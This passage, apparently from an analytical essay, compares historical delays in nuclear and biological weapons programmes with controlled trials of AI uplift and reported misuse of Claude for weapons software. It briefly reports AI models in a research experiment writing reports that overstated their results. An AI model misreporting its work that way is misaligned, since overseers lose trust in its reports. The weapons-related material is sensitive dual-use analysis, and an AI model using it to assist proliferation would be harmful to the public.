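| Ahmadpoor and Jones, distance one | Paper | Patent | 6.66 (mean) |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones, distance six | Paper | Patent | About 20 (mean) |

None of these studies measured the time from the discovery of a new mechanism to a usable weapon. Hindsight studied improved versions of missiles, mines, torpedoes and other equipment that armed forces already had. Across all the systems, its teams found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something, and both were components: the transistor with its relatives, and the thermal battery. The sample included two nuclear warheads, but secrecy restricted the teams to typical advances in the non-nuclear parts.

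The main finding of the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering was that a better weapon comes from many small advances, none of which accounts for much of the gain. The Office thought this would probably not hold for the first fission bomb, which seemed to have come from a few very important steps by a handful of physicists.

Patents are also a poor stand-in for weapons because a patent can describe an invention that no one has manufactured. An interval that ends at a patent therefore leaves out any delay caused by industrial scale-up, testing and delivery. A patent can even predate the discovery. Szilard's chain-reaction patents came before the discovery of fission, so a count based on them would give the atomic bomb a negative interval. The similarity between the 6.66 years for direct citations and the 6.6 years from fission to Hiroshima is a coincidence.

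Citations also miss knowledge that spreads by word of mouth, as Ruhlig's fusion result apparently did, and knowledge that governments keep secret, as with tabun.

The magnetron and the laser-guided bomb are the dated cases most like Hindsight's, because both were new devices for which the armed forces already had a system and a purpose. The laser-guided bomb took eight to twelve years, which roughly matches Hindsight's nine years plus time for development, and the magnetron took less time.

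Having a purpose in advance greatly affects the delay between research and its use. Sixty-one percent of Hindsight's events met a requirement of a specific weapon system, and another 27 percent met a recognised need of a class of systems, so demand existed before most of the research began. Chlorine and radar were known for decades before militaries wanted them, and an average based on research for which demand already existed excludes such delays.

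The comparison is fairer if each dated history starts when a government began serious work. Measured this way, chlorine took about half a year, the fission bomb three and a half years, Britain's radar network four and a half, and American biological weapons about 25. The statistical averages fall inside that range, but the range is so wide that they would be a poor guide to any one of the four.

The same caution applies to forecasts that use a single number, such as the twenty-year delay between science and technology that the economist Matt Clancy assumes. Twenty years is reasonable for technology in general, given the longer patent chains and TRACES. For a new kind of weapon, it could be far too long if a government already wants the weapon and has the factories, or far too short if neither is true.

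## How long later builders took, and what documents could not teach them

After August 1945 every government knew that a fission bomb could work. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, testified that year that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off", and that the world's scientists learned more from this than they could have from anything else (Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*).

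Later builders could therefore skip the discovery stage, but none matched the American pace. This suggests that discovery was not the main thing that slowed the Americans.

### Seventeen programmes

Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* compares 17 states that decided to build a nuclear explosive. It measures the time from that decision to the first successful test, or to the first operational weapons if the state did not test.

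| State | Decision | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Success |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | Success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Success |
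| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Success |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Success |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 | Open when Hymans wrote |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, according to Hymans. Only three of the ten later projects succeeded, after 5, 18 and 29 years, an average of about 17. That average leaves out the seven projects that had not produced a bomb. If those are treated as censored cases, the Kaplan–Meier median is 29 years for the later projects and six for the earlier ones. The 29-year median is only a rough estimate, because the method assumes that the states that gave up would otherwise have progressed at the same rate as the rest, and some of them would probably never have finished.

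The dates are also disputed. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a chronology in a 1995 study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They give Israel about 11 years and South Africa eight. Using either figure would make the slowdown slightly larger. Hymans calls all such chronologies unreliable, but he finds the same trend in the others.

### What a stolen design saved

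The Soviet programme had documents from the Manhattan Project, but nobody from the project joined the Soviet team. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy it with Stalin's full support and tested its first bomb in August 1949. This took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken.

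Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that what Fuchs supplied "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". His colleagues still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. He first asked for 70 people, which officials thought was a lot, and eventually needed many times that number. Manufacturing caused most of the trouble, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer took charge of it.

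The stolen documents were still useful to the Soviet Union, which had to build an atomic industry just after a devastating war. Together with an official American history published in 1945, they gave Soviet scientists the confidence to pursue fewer methods in parallel than the Americans had. The documents probably saved money and prevented false starts, and without them the work might have taken longer than four years.

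Britain had the personal experience that the Soviet Union lacked. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory after the Americans cut off cooperation in 1946. Early plans called for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon itself. Britain tested a bomb that October, five years after work on the weapon began.

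Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, partly because other British organisations were reluctant to release skilled staff and partly because the country had less to spend on producing bomb material. If skills passed on in person had been the main bottleneck, Britain should have finished first. Between these two countries, at least, priority and industrial scale seem to have mattered more than tacit knowledge.

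The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, comes closer to showing the effect of design skill alone. When it opened in 1952, it had access to Los Alamos's records and the national stock of bomb material. Its first two tests, in spring 1953, failed, and it had no success until March 1955. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis concludes that even well-trained people with every document may lack the skill to make a weapon. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so some of the delay came from ambition rather than a lack of skill.

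With the hydrogen bomb, however, some later builders were faster than the first. The United States took seven years to get from its first fission test to its first thermonuclear one. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, China took three years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five and France eight. The Soviet figure is disputable, since many historians count only a device tested in 1955 as a true hydrogen bomb, but even that date gives six years, one fewer than the United States took.

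The Americans spent years without a workable design for a hydrogen bomb. Their successors knew that one existed, and most of them were faster. Five countries are too few to prove that this knowledge helped, and the later ones also had better computers by the time they turned to hydrogen bombs. Knowing that the fission bomb worked did not help countries build the plants for it any sooner.

### Why the later programmes slowed down

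Most experts expected the opposite trend. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs. Hymans argues that analysts who made such forecasts looked only at the technology and ignored how governments manage the people who work on it.

He thinks scientists work well when leaders respect their professional standards and leave them alone. Strong state institutions restrain leaders from interfering, while weak ones allow or even encourage it. More of the later projects were in states with weak institutions, so more of them went badly.

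Hymans argues that experience with nuclear technology cannot explain why later builders took longer, because the first three had almost none and nearly all the later ones already had a research reactor. He also doubts that later leaders wanted the bomb less. His list includes only states that had decided to build one, and France succeeded in six years although several prime ministers tried to ignore the decision. He finds that treaties, alliances, military threats and wealth help explain some cases, but not the whole trend.

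Iraq is his clearest example of bad management. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, a relative of Saddam Hussein, took over a project that had slowly begun to make progress. He switched it to another method of enriching uranium and frightened the scientists with impossible deadlines. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of the book, sums up the result as ten years and a billion dollars spent with no bomb. In China, by contrast, Mao wanted the weapon badly but left the project to Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser.

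In another study of Iraq, which also covered Libya, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that frightened scientists and officials in both countries gave their dictators unrealistic accounts of their progress. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) cite her work in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* to support the view that the structure of a state affects its technical results.

Hibbs accepts that the cases show the value of good management, but he points out that Hymans has a more ambitious aim, a general theory of why projects are efficient. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, hold that any well-industrialised country could have a bomb less than three years after deciding to build one. Their claim fits the table better than it first appears to, because most of the states that tried after 1970 were not well industrialised. That change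 would have raised the average time even if management had stayed the same.

South Africa, the fastest of the later builders, had prepared its workforce long beforehand. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how the country sent scientists to American and European laboratories from the early 1960s, officially for civilian work. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Some of the time South Africa needed therefore came before the start date in the table.

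Every programme after China's also had to be kept secret. Export controls made some equipment harder to buy, and in 1981 Israel bombed the reactor from which Iraq may have hoped to get plutonium. Delay can itself lead to bad management, since a leader is more likely to impose a new boss and a deadline on a project that is already late. Management probably explains Iraq's last years better than it explains the trend across ten countries.

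### What weapon designers said they could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi offer a different account of Iraq. The country had bought advanced equipment from firms in several Western countries and had searched the published literature thoroughly. In their view, it lacked skilled people, whom it could not buy as it had bought the equipment. Both accounts can be true, because frightened scientists whose instructions keep changing have little chance to build up skill.

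Their wider argument rests on the history of Los Alamos, the programmes of later builders, and interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of the American weapons laboratories. The first plans for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. In early 1943 physicists understood the idea of the bomb well, but they had badly underestimated the practical work of building one.

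By the late 1980s, designers had far better theory and some of the world's fastest computers, yet they still described their work as an art. They considered a prediction of a weapon's power pretty good if it came within 25 percent of the measured result. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

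People can lose knowledge of this kind if nobody practises it. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that after a long enough break, say two generations, a state that wanted nuclear weapons again would partly have to reinvent them, even with all the documents. They call this loss "uninvention". Judgement seemed to drift during a three-year pause in American testing that began in 1958. As some senior staff left, the laboratories came to trust their computer programs more. A later test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons.

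*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) develops the idea of uninvention into a framework for lasting disarmament that includes the erosion of tacit knowledge alongside changes to materials and institutions. But MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that uninvention could never be complete, because people would still remember that the weapons had worked.

One weakness of the interviews is that many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and claiming that only testing could keep their judgement sound helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. So did the laboratories' computer specialists, although they had more reason to believe in their computer programs.

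A harder problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and cruder ones may demand less judgement. In a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing they found rules out a crude device made fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. The histories of later builders don't settle the point either. Nearly every state designed its bomb while making the material for it, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken.

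Dennis draws a more modest conclusion, that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but probably does not stop it. According to news reports he cites, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build what was in the drawings, which they eventually did.

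Iran's engineers had the information and materials to make centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but many of the machines destroyed themselves in operation because technicians had not taken a simple precaution during assembly. Carrigan estimates that finding the cause took weeks. A programme with enough such gaps in knowledge can lose years to them.

Somebody could have written this precaution down in a sentence, though, so it was not tacit knowledge in the strict sense. Much of what builders learn by trial and error may likewise be merely unrecorded. The designer who gave up on his textbook believed that he had knowledge of the tacit kind. The difference matters because better manuals or advice can supply a missing sentence but may not replace ten years of practice.

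Successful nuclear states have almost always relied on their own citizens, some of whom they sent abroad to train, rather than on foreigners who already had the skill. After 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would move to states that wanted a bomb. According to Carrigan, that exodus never happened, although many of the scientists emigrated to the West.

### The Nth Country Experiment

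In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory began a secret experiment to see how far a newcomer could get using published knowledge. American officials were worried about the "Nth country", whichever state might get the bomb next. The laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a credible nuclear weapon without classified information. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

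The fullest public account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtained the declassified reports. The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody gave away an answer through a facial expression. The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took three years of part-time work, totaling about three person-years.

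Dobson and Selden finished in the spring of 1967 and then briefed government agencies around the country. A Livermore weapons expert told them only after the last briefing that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. The laboratory declared the experiment a success. Outsiders cannot check this, because the Department of Energy still withholds the design, the list of sources and the conclusions about whether the device was practicable.

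In one respect, the experiment may have overstated how long the design would take. The physicists chose the harder of two approaches, partly because it interested them more, and said they could have finished the easier one much sooner. Two reviewers pointed out that a government in a hurry might not make the same choice.

In other respects the physicists had advantages. James Frank, who edited the official report, did not think just any three physicists could have done the same, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. When they wanted an experiment, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). Khariton's team had to do its own experiments.

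The physicists also never had to make anything. They assumed their imaginary country had the factories and workshops it needed, and according to the report, plutonium would probably be the country's largest expense. Los Alamos had accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, and a paper design replaces only part of the laboratory's work, because it also had to build and test the bombs.

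Still, the experiment is good evidence against a strong form of the tacit-knowledge argument, that nobody can design a bomb without learning from somebody who has. It provides no evidence about machinists, chemists or production managers, whose difficulties take up much of the Soviet and British histories. Frank rejected the popular belief that a few sheets of paper could give another country the secret of the bomb. He told his audiences that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

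### Why skills in biological weapons failed to transfer

A nuclear design is of limited use without bomb material, which is hard to make. For biological weapons, the knowledge is the harder part, according to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist at George Mason University (George Mason University, 2024). Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draws on interviews with people who worked in the Soviet and American programmes. On the podcast Hear This Idea, she disputed the common view that a weapon takes only biological materials, scientific knowledge and equipment.

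She argues that laboratory instructions are incomplete because researchers adapt them to local conditions and rarely record the changes. Researchers usually learn a method from a colleague who comes to demonstrate it. Even a demonstration can fail, because some of the knowledge belongs to a team used to working together with particular tools, and an expert who moves alone doesn't bring that part along.

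The organisation around scientists can make their work harder. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages and secrecy led staff to focus on following procedure, and some faked results. The American programme suffered from low priority, poor coordination and repeated reorganisation. Hymans found similar problems in nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union still produced very large amounts of biological agents, so these obstacles did not stop a state willing to fund the work for decades.

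Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, reached a similar conclusion. She found that making a militarily useful weapon took more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure, because some of the necessary skills existed only in the accumulated experience of the people who had worked on it.

Like the bomb designers, veterans of these programmes may overrate how rare their skills are. But their accounts help explain why no large biological attack had happened, which audiences almost always asked the physician Amesh Adalja when he lectured on how easy biological weapons were to make. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) admits that he had never had an answer that satisfied him, and says the book changed how he thought about the question.

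One of the book's cases is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious movement that recruited trained scientists and wanted to kill huge numbers of people. Its attempts to spread disease in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin, which German chemists had discovered in 1938. In March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

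Aum started more than half a century after the first builders and had money, published chemistry and years to work, but it still fell far short of what it intended. A lack of tacit knowledge probably contributed, as did the need to work in secret under a leader whom few dared to contradict. One group's failure is not enough to show how much each cause mattered, and another group with better judgement might have done more harm with the same resources.

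### Skills that moved into machines

These histories are getting old, and some of the skills they describe have since become easier to buy. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a 1980s technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the technique into a machine that takes little training to use. Companies also sell ready-made kits and make DNA to order, so a laboratory can pay for some results without learning how to produce them.

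Eden and colleagues raise this objection to *Barriers to Bioweapons*. The book does not discuss CRISPR, a gene-editing method published in 2012, as the book was nearing completion, that made precise changes to DNA much easier. They ask which skills the new tools still require and how often the tools go wrong.

According to George Mason University's summary, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Iraq's nuclear programme partly supports her view, because it bought excellent machines but still lacked people who could use them. PCR is evidence against it, because the machine removed the need for far more skill than it required.

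Such a change shortens a whole programme only if the skill it replaces was delaying the rest of the work. Difficulty in copying DNA did not delay the American biological weapons programme or make Soviet staff fake their results. Routine laboratory steps are easier to standardise and sell than the ability to work out why a process has failed or to keep a large team working honestly.

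## Controlled tests of what AI adds

PCR machines automated a scarce laboratory skill. AI models might replace other skills by advising people, or do some of the research themselves. Since 2025 researchers have tested both possibilities. Most of the tests score an AI system working alone on a set task. Only a few compare people who have AI with people who do not, which is the direct way to measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance due to AI.

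### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves molecular biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of three AI companies, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but nobody showed them how to do the work. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

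The participants attempted five routine tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping human cells alive. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks. Together, the three tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
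| Three core tasks, forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Three core tasks, result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Cell culture, result | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 79.7% (51 of 64) |

AI made no detectable difference to the main measure. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance for the whole group but reached it among people who attended regularly. The result for regular attenders deserves less weight, because people whose work was going well may have been more likely to keep coming.

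So few people finished that the trial could detect only a large effect. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13, about two and a half times the rate, for a significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but a small harm is also possible.

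Partial progress showed the same pattern. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. In a longer trial, the AI group might have finished more of the work, or the same people might have got stuck at a slightly later step.

The bottleneck is tacit knowledge, and the internet group's results are as informative about it as the comparison with AI. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, so people can apparently learn from video some of the skills that veterans of weapons programmes learned in person. However, very few people in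 either group could complete the whole sequence.

The trial does not show whether AI would help overcome a shortage of materials or help with industrial-scale production. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and set the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into a project.

### Why written tests gave higher scores

The result surprised most of the experts, partly because AI models had done so well on written tests. One model in the trial, o3, had outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an essay by one of the trial's authors, published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models.

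Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology tasks done at a computer. According to a critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy rose from 5 to 17 percent, which would mean that novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The models also scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices did not make full use of them.

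Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write the test questions in precise terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. But too little use can't be the whole explanation, because people who used AI more did no better at cell culture. During the trial, people who had AI came to rate its help lower, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

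Some of the models' advice was also wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Of the 77 people, 60 requested materials, but only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, according to the notebooks. Twelve finished the task, so the success rate for the handwork could be as high as 41 percent (12 of 29). The original analysis put it at 21 percent (12 of 56), which made the handwork look like the obstacle, because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials even though many of them had also requested wrong ones.

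If better advice had led all 60 to make the right choices, and they had then done as well as those 29, roughly 25 people would have finished instead of 12. More than half of the 60 would still have failed in the lab. Even this estimate may be too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they think future trials might find a larger benefit.

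The gap between written and practical results therefore depends on at least the quality of the model's advice and the user's hands-on skill. Newer models can give better advice, but hands-on skill may improve more slowly because it depends on the person.

Some newer written tests are closer to daily laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratories' records and asked AI agents, models that carry out a task with little supervision, to choose the next experiment. The two best agents met about 41 percent of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test comes closer than most to measuring the ability to work out what to do when a process fails, a skill that weapons programmes found hard to replace. Its marking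 may be too strict, since it rewards the choice the laboratory made, and another might have worked as well.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results, and introduces a test with 100 tasks based on raw data. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan laboratory work with DNA, but not whether their plans improve results in the lab.

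### Simulated flight software

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, which describes tests on a task much closer to weapons. Several models wrote flight software for simulated small drones, including armed ones. The stronger models succeeded in the easy settings, and nearly all the models failed in the hardest. In one test, success rates in the easiest setting ranged from 5 percent for the weakest model to 80 percent for the strongest, which succeeded 20 percent of the time across all settings.

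These tests are relevant to the shortage of skilled engineers. Anthropic says that the expertise to write such software has been scarce and expensive, and that more groups will be able to develop precise weapons as AI removes this constraint. However, the tests do not directly measure how much AI helps, because they did not compare people with and without it. An experienced team might gain little from a model that performs well in the easy settings, while a group with no engineers might gain a lot.

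Anthropic acknowledges that for equipment that has to work on a battlefield, "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware". It also expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. Laser weapons support this caution, because successful demonstrations came decades before armed forces could field them. Success in a simulator is an earlier and cheaper milestone than a demonstration with real hardware.

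The results may understate what AI can do, because the models worked alone, without the internet or a human partner who could correct simple mistakes. Anthropic therefore regards the scores as a floor. That is reasonable for writing software in a simulator, but the scores may not be a floor for building a working weapon, which also requires the hardware. Anthropic says it does not rely on the simulations to show that the threat is real, because its investigators have found people using AI for this kind of work.

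### Research with no set answer

AI could shorten the later stages of a weapons programme by providing advice and software. To shorten the discovery stage or supply a missing theory, it would have to produce new ideas and find out which are right. The available tests of this ability are in machine learning, the field that produces AI.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a way of training AI. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-developed method that the models had never seen. After the researchers adjusted for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

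Both models wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. A laboratory that used such agents would have to check their work, which would offset some of the time saved.

Even newer models, which had probably encountered the human method during training, did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. They also call recent progress exceptionally fast and think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

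*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. A different model, tried on one of the questions, failed in similar ways.

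The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help on the research. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the agents lacked judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after weak tests and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

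Two papers are a very small sample, and the researchers who judged them knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. But both were confident in their verdicts. The results appear to conflict with Owen and Bye's point about carrying out ideas, since these agents completed all the engineering. Both findings can be true if an agent can get an experiment to run but can't make a new method work well.

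Agents do better when somebody else has chosen the problem and progress is easy to score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose and interpret experiments on eight set problems, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt. The 95 percent range for the computing advantage is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Kirgis and colleagues list several earlier tests in which agents beat experts at improving scores on a fixed measure.

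Choosing the problem seems to be harder. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent set its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, but below the standard of a main conference and low in novelty. Nobody had checked those reviewers against human decisions, so their ratings are only a rough guide.

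The hydrogen bomb required both calculations to test the old design and an idea for a better one. The controlled tests suggest that AI would help with the calculations sooner than with the new idea. They may also overstate how much AI would speed up work in physics or biology, because machine-learning experiments run on computers and can return results within hours, and faster thinking saves less time when each experiment takes months.

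### How quickly the results date

Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, six months after it ended, and by then the models it tested were old. METR counts four new leading models released during the eight weeks of the trial alone. Participants received two of these, one only in the last week. The trial also took four people more than a year to prepare and run, while AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

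A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 for the same programming task. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what the others achieved in eight. Both groups used AI, so the 1.8-fold speed-up measures only the difference between the models. The task was also done entirely on a computer, where better advice matters most.

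Even the rate of progress depends on the measure. The best models' advantage, which Sherburn measures as computing saved, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Progress did not speed up when measured by the final scores in the same test. Forecasts of when AI will speed up research could therefore differ greatly depending on which trend they use.

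A null result with older models still makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and the kind of people who took part, though not for later models or more skilled users. It also shows that both groups did much worse than experts had forecast. The internet group's success rate will stay useful for longer than the comparison between the groups, because it does not depend on the AI model. METR says that this baseline had been a major point of disagreement and that future trials can now build on it. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether written tests still overstate the practical benefit.

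The larger gap is that the trials tested novices, while the weapons programmes in the historical record employed trained scientists and engineers. AI might help experts more, because they can ask better questions and notice more mistakes in the answers, or less, because they already know much of the information it can provide. METR wants researchers to start designing trials with expert teams now, but expects these trials to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

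## Recorded uses of AI in weapons work and in peaceful research

Controlled tests have mostly left out trained engineers, but some were already using AI for weapons work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases that the company found among users of its model Claude and shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Six involved conventional weapons, and five involved biological research that could have served a weapons programme.

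### Six conventional-weapons cases

| Where | What the users did with Claude | Stage | Physical result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Wrote guidance software for a rocket and longer-range missiles | Engineering | One rocket test, apparently a failure |
| Russia | Wrote software for a swarm of attack drones | Engineering | Code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | Drafted a specification and a proposal for a system to intercept torpedoes | Funding and engineering | None |
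| China | Wrote software for planning attacks on air defences | Engineering | None |
| Russia | Looked for suppliers of goods with civilian and military uses | Production | Unclear |
| China | Compiled briefings on foreign microwave weapons | Before any funding decision | None |

The four groups that worked directly on weapons already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware, and they used Claude mainly as extra staff. The group in Yemen used it in place of software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. One of the Chinese users had it act as a hostile reviewer of the torpedo proposal, more than 200 pages long, and improved the proposal after each round of criticism.

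A small freelance team in Russia began the drone work in mid-May 2026 and had at most three and a half months before Anthropic shut it down. In that time, the team wrote the core software, tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real boards. Anthropic does not report a flight or estimate how long the team would have needed without AI.

The rocket test in Yemen is the only field trial in the six cases. Within hours of the apparent failure, the group returned to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. AI may well have shortened that analysis, but the group still needed another rocket to test the answer. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

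### Biological research with an unclear purpose

The five biological cases are harder to interpret. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. One case began with a grant application to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone intended to use the work for a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

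Most of the help Anthropic describes came early in the research. Claude drafted one user's entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. It helped another user with planning and data analysis for bird flu research over several weeks. Anthropic judged that help limited and mainly clerical, partly because the user had access only to its weaker models. Anthropic inferred that some laboratory work was under way in both the chikungunya and bird flu cases, but it reports no biological weapon in any of the five cases.

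Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even a full record of a scientist's questions might not reveal the purpose of the work, because the scientist may not know it. Anthropic notes that most researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive.

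### What one company can see

Anthropic sees what people ask its models but usually little of what they do in their workshops. It says its view of the Yemeni programme was limited. At least one of the Chinese users also ran a different AI model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not observe the work. People who use only other companies' models, or models they run themselves, do not appear in Anthropic's records.

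Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they cannot show how common such work is. Outsiders cannot check the company's account against the conversations. There is no comparison group, so the cases show that people found AI useful but not how much it added to what they could do. None of the weapons or biological cases involved the company's most capable models, which may be able to help more.

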